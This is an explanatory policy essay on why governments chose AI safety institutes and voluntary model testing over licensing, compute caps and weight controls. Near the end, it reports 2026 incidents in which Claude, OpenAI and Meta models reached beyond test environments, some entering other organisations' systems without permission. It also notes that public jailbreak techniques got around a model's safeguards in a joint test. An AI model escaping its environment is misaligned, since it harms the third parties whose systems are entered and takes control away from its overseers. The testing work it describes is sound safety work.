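# Why governments adopted AI safety institutes and voluntary testing but not licensing or compute caps

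## What the commissioned studies recommended

In 2023 and 2024 several governments ordered, paid for or wrote studies of the risks that the most capable artificial intelligence systems might pose. Several of the best-known studies contained no policy proposals. The milder measures under discussion included setting up an institute to test new models and asking companies to publish safety policies. The stricter ones included requiring a licence to train a large model, capping the size of training runs, making developers liable for harm, and controlling who may hold a finished model. Britain and the United States soon had institutes and testing agreements, but mostly did not adopt licences, caps or new liability rules. In 2026, however, the US government used export law to hold back two released models.

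### Frontier models, training computation and weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, used nearly the same definition and gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples. Models drop out of this category as the technology improves, which is awkward for lawmakers, who need something to measure. The usual candidate is training computation, or "compute", which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, each of which is one operation.

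Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, carefully chosen material. Pre-training uses the vast majority of the computation and produces most of the core capabilities. British officials estimated that training computation had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade. They also described the "scaling laws" researchers had found, which show that a model gets predictably better at predicting the next word with more computation and data. Nobody could reliably foresee which specific abilities would appear. Computation is therefore a rough sign of capability, and the largest training runs are so expensive that few organisations can attempt them.

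Training compute also becomes a less reliable indicator of a model's capability over time. The same officials cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halve the computation needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, a result that takes eight units of computation today will take one unit in three years, and a rule written around a fixed number of FLOP will cover fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

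*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes thresholds of training computation above which developers must report, evaluate a model's capabilities or monitor incidents. A compute cap is stricter because it prohibits training above a set amount of computation, either outright or unless the developer has permission.

Model weights are the parameters a model learns in training, which RAND, an American research organisation, describes as encoding the model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. In 2023 the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, but someone with access to a finished model could improve it for a tiny fraction of that price by fine-tuning it or connecting it to software tools. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, which people often loosely call open source.

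### Studies that described risks

The British government published its discussion paper on 26 October 2023, the day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI and a week before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's press release that day, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented the paper as the government's first published report on frontier AI's capabilities and risks, with intelligence assessments among its sources. The paper contained almost nothing on policy. It stated that it was not a policy position of the government, acknowledged that some experts thought certain risks were overstated, and concluded that more research was necessary.

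A companion paper from the UK Government Office for Science, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), stated even more explicitly that it was not "a policy paper". It drew on consultations with more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. They disagreed widely about when the first artificial general intelligence (an AI able to match people across most tasks) might arrive, giving dates from 2025 to 2070, and some answered never. The paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems that people misused or failed to control, though many of the experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. It also warned that many of those who predicted imminent general intelligence had a commercial interest in it. It came closest to policy when it remarked that legal and organisational measures, including "approval processes", could help to manage the risks. Such a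 process is effectively a licence, but the paper listed it only as a possibility.

The British papers contain few recommendations because of the kind of papers they were. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which grew out of the same work, records that most of the experts consulted thought policy intervention necessary, but it does not turn that view into a list of measures. The British papers therefore contain very few recommendations that the government later ignored.

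The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI is the same type of study. It summarises the scientific evidence on capabilities, risks and technical safeguards and leaves the choice of policy to governments. Governments agreed at Bletchley to commission it, and the work was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had also reviewed the British discussion paper. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the final one in January 2025.

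The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, described good safety practices in some detail but did not require companies to follow them. For this document, officials had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as a company's models grow more capable. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta responded. The accompanying announcement, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, noted that the practices did not represent government policy "that must be enacted".

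Two later American studies also stopped short of recommending new controls. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the federal government to collect and weigh evidence on open weights before restricting them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offered principles without arguing for any particular bill.

### The Gladstone action plan

The most drastic proposals came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a US State Department bureau that deals with weapons proliferation invited bids for a report on AI. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the bureau needed the report to help it decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitored. Gladstone won the $250,000 federal contract and delivered 247 pages on 26 February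 2024. The report was released publicly on 11 March, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*.

The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who ran the firm, wrote *Defense in Depth* (2024) with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. They had spoken with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the leading AI laboratories. *Defense in Depth* went far beyond the bureau's question. It described the dangers of weaponisation (the use of AI in biological, chemical or cyber attacks) and loss of control (a developer no longer being able to contain its own system). Against both it proposed several overlapping controls, so that if one control failed the result would not be fatal, and arranged them in five "lines of effort".

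The plan's first line of effort covers roughly one to three years and relies on the executive branch, because the authors feared that ordinary lawmaking would not keep up with events. An AI Observatory would keep the government informed about developments in the field. The government would impose interim safeguards on developers, overseen by an interagency task force, and would place controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, which VentureBeat described as cloud services, models and hardware. Even the interim safeguards were to be compulsory, with no initial period of voluntary pledges.

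The second set of recommendations covers preparedness. Officials would receive training, agencies would form working groups, and analysts would draw up contingency plans for particular scenarios and a framework of warning signs for AI incidents. The third set would fund technical work, including research into keeping very capable systems safe and under control, and safety and security standards that the government would review regularly.

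The plan's fourth line covers action by Congress, with measures meant to last from about the fourth year onward. Harris and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) with power to write rules and to license the development and deployment of advanced AI. They also proposed civil and criminal liability, which could reach every level of the supply chain, and emergency powers against fast-moving incidents. The fifth line would extend the regime abroad. An International AI Agency would monitor and verify compliance with safeguards set in international law, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the spread of AI technology.

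Harris and colleagues connect these lines through what they call the "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current best. If that time is 18 months, a government that discovers a hostile project at its start has 18 months to respond. Contingency planners would work out how much warning they need, and regulators would then limit training to preserve that much warning. Their example used a target of 18 months, with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as the system to be matched. They expected regulators to choose their own thresholds and revise them, so the example's numbers are not recommendations.

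TIME, which obtained the full document before publication, reported how the limits would work. Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Leading companies would need government permission both to train and to deploy models above a lower threshold. The new agency could raise the ceiling once developers had shown enough evidence that the best existing models were safe, or lower it if existing models proved to have dangerous capabilities. The ceiling was meant to ease the race between developers and slow the chip industry's push for faster hardware. To enforce it, the government could explore tying export licences for chips to built-in technology that reveals whether they are being used in a very large training run.

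The study acknowledged that this design's limit on computation may eventually stop working, because as algorithms improve, the same capability requires less computation. It suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might harm American industry and be unfeasible.

The recommendation on open weights was more tentative than the proposed ban on training, but still far-reaching. TIME reported that authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail a possible penalty. The reasoning is that users can cheaply strip out a published model's safety training, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. "You just take the damage," Edouard Harris told VentureBeat. He acknowledged that open models benefit safety research, and told TIME that the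 team had spent a long time looking for ways around such a proposal. He also said that no one yet knew how to determine how dangerous an outsider could make an open model. That uncertainty seriously weakens the case for prison terms, and it supports thorough testing before release more than a general ban.

British officials had started from similar technical premises. They also wrote that people with access to a trained model could enhance it cheaply, and that open models would almost certainly keep improving while trailing the frontier. They called this a different regulatory challenge but recommended no response. The two governments' studies differ on this point more because their authors understood their jobs differently than because they disagreed about how the technology works.

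Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told TIME that the ban on large training runs was "extremely unlikely to be adopted". He said American policy attached transparency and other duties to large runs but did not make any such runs illegal, and he expected that to continue unless there was an outside shock. On open weights, he said US law had limited reach and wondered whether developers would move to Europe.

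The plan also had no official standing. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government, and the department did not answer TIME's questions about it. Harris and colleagues wrote that some of their recommendations might be flawed and asked for specialists to vet the details. They also wrote that excessive regulation could hurt innovation and competitiveness.

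### The recommendations by type

Sorting the proposals by what they would require of developers separates measures that can look similar. For instance, an observatory and a licensing agency are both institutions, but only the agency can stop a model.

| Type | Recommendation or request | What a developer would have to do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | An AI Observatory and an interagency task force at home; an International AI Agency abroad | Nothing, until rules give these bodies something to oversee | Harris and colleagues |
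| Voluntary practice | Companies set out their safety policies in nine areas | Publish the policies, if it chooses | UK Government |
| Licence | A new federal agency decides who may train and deploy models above a threshold | Obtain permission first | Harris and colleagues; TIME |
| Training limit | Congress bans training above a higher threshold, which the agency sets | Keep its training runs below the ceiling | TIME |
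| Liability | Congress creates civil and criminal liability along the AI supply chain | Answer in court for harm or violations | Harris and colleagues |
| Weight control | Authorities consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights | Keep the weights private | TIME |

Five of the six rows rest on a single study. People who say that governments commissioned warnings and then declined to license or cap AI are mostly describing what happened to the Gladstone plan, since the British papers and the International Scientific Report recommended neither measure. The bureau that paid for the plan probably could not have put its central parts into effect, because a licensing agency, a ban on training and new liability all required Congress to act.

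### Match and uptake

Governments sometimes do what a study recommends for unrelated reasons, so this section distinguishes matches from uptake. A match is a measure that a study recommended and that now exists, whether or not the study influenced its adoption. Uptake is a match for which there is evidence that the study influenced the decision.

A safety institute is a government body that tests and researches advanced AI but cannot forbid its release. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley summit, at the start of November 2023. The plan by Harris and colleagues, which called for an observatory, safety research and standards, partly matches the two institutes but cannot have caused them, because it was delivered almost four months later. They knew that such bodies were appearing, and noted that recently established offices could take on some of the functions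 they proposed.

The Harris brothers had been briefing US officials on AI risk since 2021, so they may have influenced policy before their study was published. In a press release by Gladstone AI, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credited the firm with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. This is a supporter's account in the company's own publicity. It concerns officials' general understanding and does not connect any briefing to the decision to found an institute.

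The dates don't show whether the British papers influenced policy. Officials called for more research in late October 2023, and within days the same government announced an institute to do it. The paper may have contributed to that decision, but it is at least as likely that ministers had already chosen a policy that produced both the paper and the institute. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* later said that departments had used the scenarios first drafted in 2023 widely across government. If so, the scenarios were read, but that doesn't show that they changed a decision. Evidence of that could be a minister citing them as a reason or a bill including a passage from the study.

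Similarly, the absence of a measure such as licensing does not show that officials read the case for it and rejected it.

### Three explanations to test

The simplest explanation is that governments chose the measures that required the least money, legal authority and evidence to defend. A government can start an institute with a budget and a ministerial decision, but a licensing regime needs a statute, expert staff and a defensible test for refusing permission. If this explanation is right, we would expect governments to adopt the measures their existing powers allow and leave the rest, regardless of what companies think of them.

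Industry opposition would produce a different pattern. Companies would accept the measures they could tolerate and defeat the ones that threatened their products or their freedom to publish. In 2024 Jeremie Harris expressed a version of this view, telling VentureBeat that large technology companies were spending billions to lobby for light regulation. He was promoting proposals of his own and gave no evidence there for the figure. Liability helps distinguish the effect of opposition from that of public cost, because courts already exist to hear claims and the heaviest expense would fall on developers. If governments don't adopt liability either, a lack of public money is a poor explanation.

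The remaining possible explanation is a change of government. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, so the leaders who commissioned or received the early studies soon left office. If elections explain the outcome, measures should have stalled or changed in nature soon after those dates. Elections would not explain the failure of any proposals that the earlier governments had already declined to pursue.

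## Safety institutes: bodies that test but cannot forbid

Britain and the United States needed no new law for their safety institutes, because hiring researchers, writing guidance and testing models with the owners' consent requires no power over anyone. Both governments placed the new offices inside existing departments and funded them with public money. Because the offices were created without legislation, a later minister can also rename them, rewrite their tasks or replace their directors without asking the legislature.

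### Britain's institute

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government announced an initial £100 million. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces this history and notes that people usually credit Britain with inventing this kind of institute. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no separate agency above it.

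The taskforce grew quickly. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, found that it had published its first progress report within 81 days of getting a leader, and had already recruited experienced staff from the leading AI companies. The government also promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030.

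By mid-2026 the renamed AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, which it needs because testing large models takes a lot of computation. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Professional Security's *Budget comments* records that the Chancellor, John Healey, included the sum in his Budget that month.

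This money came with no legal powers, and the institute can test models before release only with developers' consent. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that the institute does not certify any system as safe, partly because the science of testing has no settled standards yet.

The name changed on 14 February 2025, when the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke at the Munich Security Conference. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime would become founding principles of Britain's approach. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks Kyle singled out.

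The new name changed the institute's public purpose more than its research. In 2026 its scientists were still studying whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, whether people can control systems that do not, and whether systems could copy themselves without permission. They also studied how AI might influence people's views. These subjects go well beyond crime and defence, and the first two were central to the worries about loss of control described in the 2023 papers.

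### The American centre and its three names

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. It started with $10 million for 2024–25 and had about a dozen staff by October 2024. Its role rests on a decision by the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, he designated the institute as industry's main point of contact in government for testing frontier AI.

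Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's standards were voluntary, and it had no power to limit anyone.

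The statement gave CAISI six tasks. It would develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and compare American AI systems with those of rival countries. It would also look for hidden vulnerabilities in rivals' systems, coordinate testing with other agencies, and represent American interests abroad. The last task included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so a body founded to make AI safer now also had to oppose some safety laws.

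The range of risks also narrowed. The original institute had planned to look for solutions to "both near and long-term AI safety challenges", while CAISI was told to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as more or less the same. It stayed in NIST, kept its contact with developers and continued testing.

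The centre got its third name in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By November the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed the same six tasks with the new term substituted, and the testing agreements were still voluntary.

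The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that a loan from a federal technology fund had brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times as large. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, probably because it did not count the loan.

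In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or suppress findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

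The centre has continued to publish guidance, so the Associated Press was too sweeping when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 16 October the centre issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, together with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. Its page also lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in June. The Associated Press's complaint applies better to the centre's reports on American models.

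Closeness to political leaders has worked differently in Britain than in the United States. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer counts this among the reasons for the institute's influence across government. The American centre had just lost two directors and some of its freedom to publish when the White House drew it closer.

Members of Congress from both parties have backed bills to strengthen the centre. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to write it into law, and four senators introduced a new version in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The House Science Committee unanimously advanced a separate bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on 25 June 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by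 House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, although Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. In July, with the bill still pending, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told him that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

### How the model spread

By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or a similar body, according to Araujo and colleagues. They studied the British, American and Japanese bodies most closely and called them the "first wave". All three are technical government offices with a specific mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They do research, work on standards, and cooperate with other governments and companies. All of this work involves evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. As of October 2024, however, only Britain had published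 substantial work on particular evaluations.

Araujo and colleagues also noted that the three bodies had stayed small, avoided complicated procedures, and had not become regulators or taken charge of every government policy on AI. Staying out of regulation spared them paperwork and political fights. This fits the idea that governments adopted institutes because doing so was easy, but Araujo and colleagues deliberately left it to others to explain why the institutes emerged. They did find that the process leading to the Bletchley summit had heavily influenced all three. Governments were to some extent copying one another, and the summits gave them a place to announce the results.

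Other governments soon followed. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reported that India was holding public consultations on an institute in October 2024. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) listed institutes in India and South Korea. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the governments also formed an international network, which *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) described as a way to pool knowledge about models.

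| Place | Body | Funding and work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, founded February 2024, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Funding unclear in 2024; surveys, evaluation methods and standards, but no research and development of its own | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, an existing body that took on the role in 2024 | S$50 million setup grant from 2022; testing and research on safe design | Centre for Future Generations |
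| South Korea | An institute by November 2025 | Joined the network in 2024, before giving details of its plans | Opinio Juris; Centre for Future Generations |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024; evaluations | Araujo and colleagues; Centre for Future Generations |
| India | An institute by November 2025 | Public consultation in 2024 | Iyer; Opinio Juris |
| Australia | None yet announced when it joined the network in May 2024 | Took part in the network's founding | Variengien and Martinet |
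| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | €46.5 million from existing budgets; evaluates models and enforces the AI Act | Centre for Future Generations |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes (its name in 2024) | Ten countries and the European Union | Shares findings on models' capabilities and risks; monitors incidents | Variengien and Martinet |

The EU AI Office is the exception in the table because it can demand information from companies and punish them for breaking the EU's AI Act. It was also slower to build technical expertise, and its legal mandate evidently did not make it easier to find people who could test a frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations found that more than 104 days after its launch in May 2024, the office still had neither a chief scientist nor a head for its safety unit, whereas the American institute had hired a well-known researcher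 as head of AI safety within 74 days.

### A substitute for regulation or a first step?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in May 2024 that governments were setting up institutes instead of making binding rules. Its *Safety first?* (2024) drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations and with experts on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals. It concluded that evaluations help to explore what a model can do but cannot establish that the model is safe.

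They gave several reasons. A developer can train a model on the questions testers will use, or choose favourable tests. Small changes to a product can also alter a model's behaviour, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version the public receives. And safety depends on who uses a system and for what, which a laboratory test of the model cannot capture.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's deeper objection was that the British safety institute had too little power. A drug company cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it, but an AI developer can release a model whatever a safety institute finds. Some companies had also reportedly failed to give the British institute the early access it asked for. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted legislation that would let the British institute and other regulators compel access to models and training data,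 and block releases that appeared too dangerous. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run and suggested that the industry might pay through fees.

The comparison with medicines is useful but exposes a weakness in the proposal. Drug regulators can refuse approval because they have accepted ways to measure a drug's benefits and harms. If evaluations of AI models are as unreliable as the Ada Lovelace Institute argued, a regulator that blocked a model based on them would struggle to defend its decision. The institute answered that the power to refuse would improve the tests, since companies would have to meet standards set in the public interest. It also wanted testers to work with existing regulators on particular uses of AI, where it is clearer what counts as harm. Andrew Strait, an associate director at the institute, acknowledged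 in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that current methods offer useful insights.

Supporters of the institutes reply that a state must be able to measure a technology before it can regulate it sensibly. Variengien and Martinet argued that governments need their own knowledge of AI's capabilities to write informed policies, and that only officials with access to secret information can run some tests bearing on national security. They suggested that institutes could help set the thresholds at which rules apply. The Centre for Future Generations said the best course was to gather information first and be ready to move quickly to firmer rules once the uncertainty had fallen. In Congress, Obernolte called CAISI's evaluations essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently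 Establish CAISI*.

If institutes are a first step, some should eventually gain binding powers or at least lead to laws that other bodies enforce. Transformer noted in July 2026, nearly three years after Bletchley, that neither of the two original institutes had such powers. In October the British government gave its institute more money, but it was only "examining stronger legal protections", in the words of WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The American centre's incident practices that month were voluntary.

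The most ambitious American proposal, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan called the Great American AI Act, would still not let the centre stop a release. The centre would license independent auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft had not been introduced by July 2026, and Transformer wrote that it had almost no chance in that Congress because it would also override state laws.

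The European case does not support the first-step argument, because the law there came before the institute. The European Union began designing its AI law in 2021, without waiting for an institute to show legislators how to measure frontier models. It opened the AI Office after enacting the law, and the office took on its role in the network of institutes later. The office's slow recruitment does support a weaker version of the argument, that a regulator needs people who understand the technology to use its powers well.

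Washington's use of binding power in 2026 is even harder for the measure-first view to explain. The Commerce Department used export controls to hold back two Anthropic models. CAISI appears to have tested one of them a few days earlier, but Transformer reported that the centre was only marginally involved and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. The government could test the models and had the legal power to restrict them, but it did not make the restrictions depend on the tests.

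This record does not prove that the institutes prevented stronger laws. Britain and the United States might have passed no licensing law even without institutes, and the European Union has both testing and binding rules, so one does not exclude the other. The Ada Lovelace Institute was right that testing had not led to enforcement, but the stronger claim that testing replaced enforcement would need evidence that ministers or legislators dropped a bill because an institute existed.

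The prospect of legislation may have helped the institutes even though it has not given them new powers. Araujo and colleagues thought companies were probably more willing to open their models to a government body because they risked stricter enforcement if they refused. That pressure depends on companies believing a law could follow, and it is likely to weaken the longer governments go without passing one.

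## Voluntary testing and company commitments

AI companies promised to test their models several months before any safety institute existed. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by developers to have internal and outside experts test new systems before release. Fifteen companies had made the commitments by the end of that year. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies could choose their outside testers and faced no penalty for skipping a test.

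At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should also take part in testing models before and after release. This gave the new institutes a role, but each company still had to work out with each institute what it would hand over and when.

The companies made more detailed promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign and industry rules, counts 20 signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and reduce the risks they found. They also promised to define how much risk was too much, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This resembles a training limit, except that each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether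 a model has exceeded it.

The US institute, later renamed CAISI, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It later renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### How a pre-deployment test works

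The company and the institute first make an agreement that allows government staff to evaluate a model before and after its public release and to do related research with the company.

The company then gives the testers access to its model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Developers train a public chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a weapon learns mainly how well it refuses. Without the refusals, the tester can measure what the model can do. Testers need to know this because some users will find a way around the refusals.

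The testers concentrate on the cyber, biological and chemical risks in the American centre's mandate. NIST describes that mandate as leading unclassified evaluations, but the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, giving their feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that the centre convenes.

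After a test, the testers tell the company what they found. The company then decides what to change, whether to release the model, and when. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Companies therefore use the arrangement regularly, but the figure doesn't measure how often a test led a company to alter a model.

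The American and British institutes ran an early joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024. They compared its abilities in biology, cyber-attacks and software development with those of other models, and tried to break its safeguards. They reported in November that publicly known techniques got around the safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had already released the model in October. Other developers' models had similar weaknesses at the time, so a regulator that blocked this model for that reason would have had to block most of its competitors too.

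### Why the companies agreed

Companies get expertise from these tests that they would struggle to buy. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants to make government reviews compulsory, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, the Associated Press reported. The request suggests that OpenAI finds the tests useful, but it is weaker evidence about why OpenAI signed in 2024. A company might also support a tester that has no power to overrule it because it hopes to avoid binding regulation.

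The agreements were probably easier to accept because they included no veto. CSIS infers from the Seoul commitments that companies prefer flexible rules that let them make decisions based on their own products and business models. It thinks the text was likely negotiated with the companies over several rounds in the weeks before the summit. CSIS also writes that companies have to acknowledge their part in building legitimacy and trust, and a government test can help with both. These are an outside organisation's inferences, but they fit the terms the companies accepted.

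Many people suspect that the companies hoped to avoid legislation. This fits what Araujo and colleagues thought about the threat of enforcement, but it is also an inference. OpenAI openly called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, the same year it signed the White House commitments. That is some evidence against this motive but doesn't rule it out, because a company may support a law in general and resist a particular bill.

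Executives have openly acknowledged that one reason they cooperate is fear of the consequences of refusing. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that they considered it risky to bypass the government's tests, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. They said this in August 2026, two months after the government used export law against Anthropic. This fear helps explain why companies cooperate now, but it cannot explain the promises they made in 2023 and 2024.

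### Whether the companies kept their promises

The first complaints were about early access in Britain, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had noted them by May 2024. The Bletchley statement had not specified how much access a company had to give testers or how long before release, so a company could disappoint the testers without clearly breaking its commitment.

The Seoul commitments have a similar weakness, because a company can keep its promise to have a safety framework while making the framework less strict. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But the same argument applies to every company,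 and if they all accept it, none will pause when the others are close behind.

Accidents in 2026 tested the companies' safety practices more directly. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies had promised to manage such risks and to be open. Their controls failed, but they did disclose the failures.

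### The executive order of June 2026

The US government became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. CSIS writes that, for the first time under Trump, the White House then briefly considered some form of government review before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, talked about a process that would allow models to be released only after they had been "proven safe".

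The order that followed was much milder. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had a nearly identical draft ready in late May and invited leading AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Industry therefore got much of the reduction it wanted, although the order remained voluntary.

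*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to create a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use the framework to ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive the model before others.

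The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. If those partners get the model several weeks before the public does, the government may see it well over 30 days before its general release. News reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often described the 30 days as a period before public release instead.

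The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits only how officials can read that section. Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including export controls. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to hold back Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

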